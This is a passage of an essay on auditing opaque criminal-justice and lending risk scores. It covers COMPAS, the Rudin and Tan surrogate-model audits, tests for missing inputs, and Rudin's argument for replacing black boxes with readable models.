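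*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe as replying that the guide's equation was a "clearly informal description" and that the transformations of its variables were beyond the guide's scope. This comes close to confirming that the effect of age in COMPAS is nonlinear.

The first version of the critics' paper, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), contained a similar mistake. Its abstract said that Propublica had assumed a linear effect of age. The published version corrected this to say that ProPublica had used three age groups.

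### How much of the race finding survives

The argument about age shows only that ProPublica's race term could be an artefact. To test whether it is one, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race cut a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562, and other methods improved by similar amounts. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

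That conclusion seems too strong, because average error is an insensitive measure of a gap between groups. About half of the defendants in ProPublica's sample were Black, so by a rough calculation, accounting for a constant gap of 0.22 points between Black and other defendants would reduce the error by about as much as the researchers observed. On their age curve, 0.22 points is the difference between a defendant of 20 and one of 24. A more direct check would be to refit ProPublica's regression with the curved age term and see how much of the race term remains.

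The critics' surrogate also produced the doubtful finding that the general score depends only weakly on criminal history, which would be strange in a score for reoffending. Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When the researchers counted arrests instead and applied the same method, they found a somewhat clearer relationship.

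A score could "depend on race" directly or indirectly. The formula in Northpointe's guide has no term for race, so changing only the race on a form would presumably leave the score the same. ProPublica asked whether Black and white defendants with similar records get different scores. They could, if the questionnaire includes questions about things that differ between the groups, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the question belongs in the score, and the auditor can't judge this without the answers.

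Those answers were missing. Rudin and colleagues counted 26 questionnaire items in the general score and could calculate only four of them. For the violence score, they had 11 of 26. Any surrogate fitted to this file has to attribute the effect of the missing answers to its available inputs, including race.

### Comparing a copy of the score with a model of outcomes

*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for auditors who have a system's scores and the real outcomes but cannot submit test cases to it. The auditor fits two readable models to the same cases and inputs, one to predict the system's scores and the other to predict the real outcomes. Where the two models differ, the system may be giving a factor more or less weight than the outcomes justify.

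Both models add up a separate curve for each input, and sometimes a term for a pair of inputs:

$$h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

An analyst can subtract one such model from the other, curve by curve. Tan and colleagues chose this form over trees because there is no obvious way to subtract one tree from another. They first stretch or squeeze a system's score scale, if necessary, so that scores rise in step with actual risk. They did this for Chicago's police score because actual risk hardly rose with the score below 350 and rose sharply above it.

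The audits began with two scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a formula that other researchers had proposed for judging whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. The surrogate, fitted to 126,457 stops, each with 40 recorded inputs, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero.

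The other was the Chicago police's score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The published file has 16 inputs, and the police say that the score uses eight. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the rest, which include race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to some of the unused inputs, so the score left out some information about shootings that they contained. This is about as good a test as an auditor can get on a real system, although the file happened to contain every input that mattered to the score.

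For COMPAS, the two models agreed closely on the number of prior offences and differed on three other factors:

- **Race.** The surrogate put Black defendants at higher risk, and white defendants at lower risk, than the outcomes justified.
- **Sex.** The surrogate put women at higher risk than the outcomes justified. ProPublica had found something similar, since 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of men.
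- **Age.** Between 20 and 70 the models were alike. At 18 and 19 the surrogate showed a low risk, while in the outcome model the risk was at its highest.

Tan and colleagues let age follow whatever curve fit the data, rather than dividing people into age groups, and still found a racial difference. ProPublica's use of age groups therefore can't fully explain the difference it found.

But the result for age is a reason to distrust this surrogate too. Rudin and colleagues' curve is steepest for the youngest defendants and highest at 18, the opposite of what Tan and colleagues found. Rudin and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing questionnaire answers. If 18-year-olds tend to answer some question differently, a surrogate without that question will treat the difference as an effect of age. Rudin and colleagues try to avoid this by looking only at the lowest scores, but they have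 to assume that at most ages somebody gave the least risky answer to every question, including those whose answers the researchers couldn't see. Tan and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that COMPAS handles combinations of factors poorly and compensates by lowering the scores of the very young. They also note that only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20.

The fourth system was the loan rating model of Lending Club, an online lender. Tan and colleagues used loans from 2007 to 2011, a period that includes the housing crisis. In the real outcomes, having a mortgage added more to the risk of default in 2007 and 2008 than later. The lender's scores changed in the same direction but much less, possibly because the company was slow to update its model. A list of important factors wouldn't have shown this difference, because the effect of a mortgage depended on the year.

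### Factors the auditor can't see

Tan and colleagues also offer a test for missing inputs. Suppose COMPAS uses drug use as an input, drug use makes reoffending more likely, and the auditor's data doesn't include it. The surrogate will then mispredict drug users' scores, and the outcome model will mispredict whether they reoffend. The two models' errors will be correlated because they will tend to be large for the same people.

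The correlation was indistinguishable from zero for Lending Club and the stop-and-frisk formula, close to zero for Chicago, and between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS. The COMPAS correlation is weak, and it could also arise if some defendants are hard for any model to predict. But it fits with the number of missing questionnaire items and with how poorly every surrogate matched COMPAS. The table shows each surrogate's typical error.

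| Score | Scale | Linear model | Curves with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Stop-and-frisk formula | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

An error of 2 is large on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were evenly spread, guessing the average every time would give a typical error of 2.9, so the best surrogate leaves about half of the variation unexplained. A random forest, which can fit almost any shape, did no better than the curves, and adding 3,000 defendants to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. The large error is therefore probably due to limited information in the file rather than the simplicity of the readable models.

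The test can detect a missing factor only if the system uses it and it also helps to predict the outcome. If a lender marked people down for the first letter of their surname, the surrogate would make errors because of it but the outcome model wouldn't, so the two models' errors would be uncorrelated and the test would miss the factor. This matters for audits because arbitrary factors of this kind are among those an auditor would most like to find.

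### What query access would settle

These audits use old data. ProPublica's COMPAS scores come from 2013 and 2014, and the Lending Club loans are older. But the disagreements over COMPAS give a fair idea of what an auditor of any system would gain from being able to submit probes.

An auditor who could query the system could settle the argument about age in an afternoon by submitting the same form with every age from 18 to 70, keeping age at first arrest fixed at 18, and plotting the results. This would require no assumptions about the people at the bottom edge of a scatter plot. The auditor would also have the complete questionnaire, so no input would be missing.

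Individual defendants would benefit too. Rudin and colleagues describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He later found the error on his form but couldn't show that it had affected the score. Querying the system twice, once with the wrong answer and once with the right one, would have shown whether it did. People being scored lack full access to the variables and the scoring logic, but Northpointe says that every agency using its instruments already has it, so a cooperative sheriff's office could presumably run such checks.

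Probes can't show whether Black and white defendants with similar records get different scores, because race isn't on the list of inputs. For that, the auditor needs data on real people and their answers. Probes also can't show whether staff enter the answers correctly. Rudin and colleagues list defendants who had long records of violent offences but got the lowest possible violence score, which they think points to wrong or missing inputs. They also say that Broward County made pretrial decisions with a score meant for parole, which probes would not reveal either.

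An auditor needs queries to learn how the system responds and the file of records to learn whom it responds to. Missing inputs limited the COMPAS audits more than missing queries did, because extra scores for the same incomplete records would have added almost nothing.

### Rudin's case for replacement

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, people should build readable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. She thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm.

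The objection rests on a dilemma. If a readable surrogate always agreed with the black box, it could make the decisions itself and nobody would need the black box. If it sometimes disagrees, people in those cases get a false account of a decision that may take away their freedom. Either way, the organisation should have used a readable model from the start.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that people shouldn't use a black box for high-stakes decisions unless it is absolutely necessary, and that it is unclear whether it ever is. The paper adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, so they don't know what they would lose by using one.

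The first half of the dilemma is sound as advice to a developer, except when the surrogate is exact but unreadable, like the 890-leaf tree that reproduces a small forest for breast cancer. The second half is strongest when the surrogate has to explain a single decision. The lender's two-leaf tree sends some refused applicants to "approve", and even a high overall fidelity score does not make that acceptable to them. The second half is weaker when an auditor uses the surrogate to decide what to investigate, because the auditor can check a suspicion before acting on it.

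### An auditor can't replace the system

People who examine a system from outside, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, have no power to replace it. If they don't describe it approximately, they usually can't describe it at all. This justifies their use of approximations, but it doesn't answer Rudin, whose advice is for the people who build and buy such systems. A county choosing a risk score can insist on a readable one, which outsiders wouldn't need to approximate.

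Rudin and colleagues ask why anyone should pay for a system like COMPAS, which needs an approximate explanation, if a readable one predicts as well. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, had told them that it was a logistic regression on a few transformed variables, and they wondered why a county would need a company or secrecy for that. They answer the usual argument that secrecy rewards companies for research by saying that academics already build comparable scores without charge.

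An outsider's surrogate can even support the case for replacement. To show that COMPAS's documentation was misleading, Rudin and colleagues had to approximate COMPAS.

### Some tasks do show an accuracy gap

Whether a readable model predicts as well depends on the task. For reoffending, the evidence favours Rudin. One model that she and her colleagues cite predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend using it, but they report that the most powerful machine-learning methods do no better than very simple rules on this problem. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that the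 study had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs and had no independent sample for validation. The first objection is fair, since most of the 137 questions are about a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score, but it doesn't change how accurate the score is.

Tan and colleagues' outcome models provide a broader comparison. The table shows the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

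| Data | Linear model | Curves with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Lending Club | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Chicago police | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Stop-and-frisk | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The forest leads only on the stop-and-frisk data, by a margin about the size of the measurement error. The datasets are all tables with a modest number of named inputs, as are the data used for most credit, welfare and bail scores. A forest isn't the strongest black box, so a stronger one might still have a small lead.

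On other kinds of data, readable models do perform worse. Frosst and Hinton's tree for printed letters and the 2026 trees for two simulated robots did much worse than the corresponding neural networks, and no readable model can do what a language model does with free text. Rudin's rule allows black boxes where they are necessary, so these cases narrow her argument but don't refute it. The organisation should be responsible for trying a readable model and publishing the difference in performance.

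Some developers can also extract a tree from the black box and let the tree make the decisions. Craven and Shavlik's extracted tree for heart disease predicted better than a simple model fitted directly to the outcomes, but Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate predicted worse than such a model, so a developer has to test both kinds of model.

Rudin and colleagues add that if an organisation picks a complicated model and approximates it afterwards, it may have overlooked a simple or fair model that predicts equally well.

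### An approximation can reveal a fault without being exact

Audits of COMPAS provide an example on each side. Rudin and colleagues' age curve was based on about 100 people and covered only one input, and the researchers couldn't explain most of what remained after accounting for age. The curve still revealed a fault in the official description, which the company nearly conceded in its reply. ProPublica's regression was also a rough approximation, and its main finding about race is still in doubt ten years later.

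The difference comes from how well each finding could be checked, not from the quality of the approximation. If the assumptions hold, a straight-line formula can't produce a curved edge, so the age curve implied that the formula was not a straight line in age, and somebody who knew whether that was true responded. The race term had many possible explanations, and nobody outside the company could rule them out. An inexact surrogate is useful for raising suspicions, but a suspicion becomes evidence of a fault only once the auditor has confirmed it on the system itself, or at least shown that it holds with a different form of surrogate and a fuller set of inputs.

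Auditors can sometimes find a fault without a surrogate or a readable model. In a commentary on the COMPAS paper, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed to audits of a health-care algorithm and of commercial face-analysis software, in which simple statistics on the systems' results were enough to reveal obvious unfairness. She also argued that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to see in a simple model than in a black box. Rudin and colleagues accept the examples but disagree about unrepresentative data, and they answer that readable models have other benefits.

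A readable score makes typing errors easier to catch, but it doesn't prevent them. California used a very simple score, and a mistyped criminal history still led to the release of a man who killed a bystander while awaiting trial.

Another argument for a readable formula is that it lets a judge see what the score leaves out. COMPAS ignores the current charge, so a defendant accused of kidnapping, with no earlier offences, got the lowest score. A judge who sees only a "1" may assume that it already accounts for the charge, while one who can read the formula knows to weigh the charge separately. This is plausible, but Rudin and colleagues report no experiment with judges. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study, people who saw the formula did worse on an unusual case unless a note flagged it, so a court that switches to a readable score would be wise to print the current charge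 beside it.
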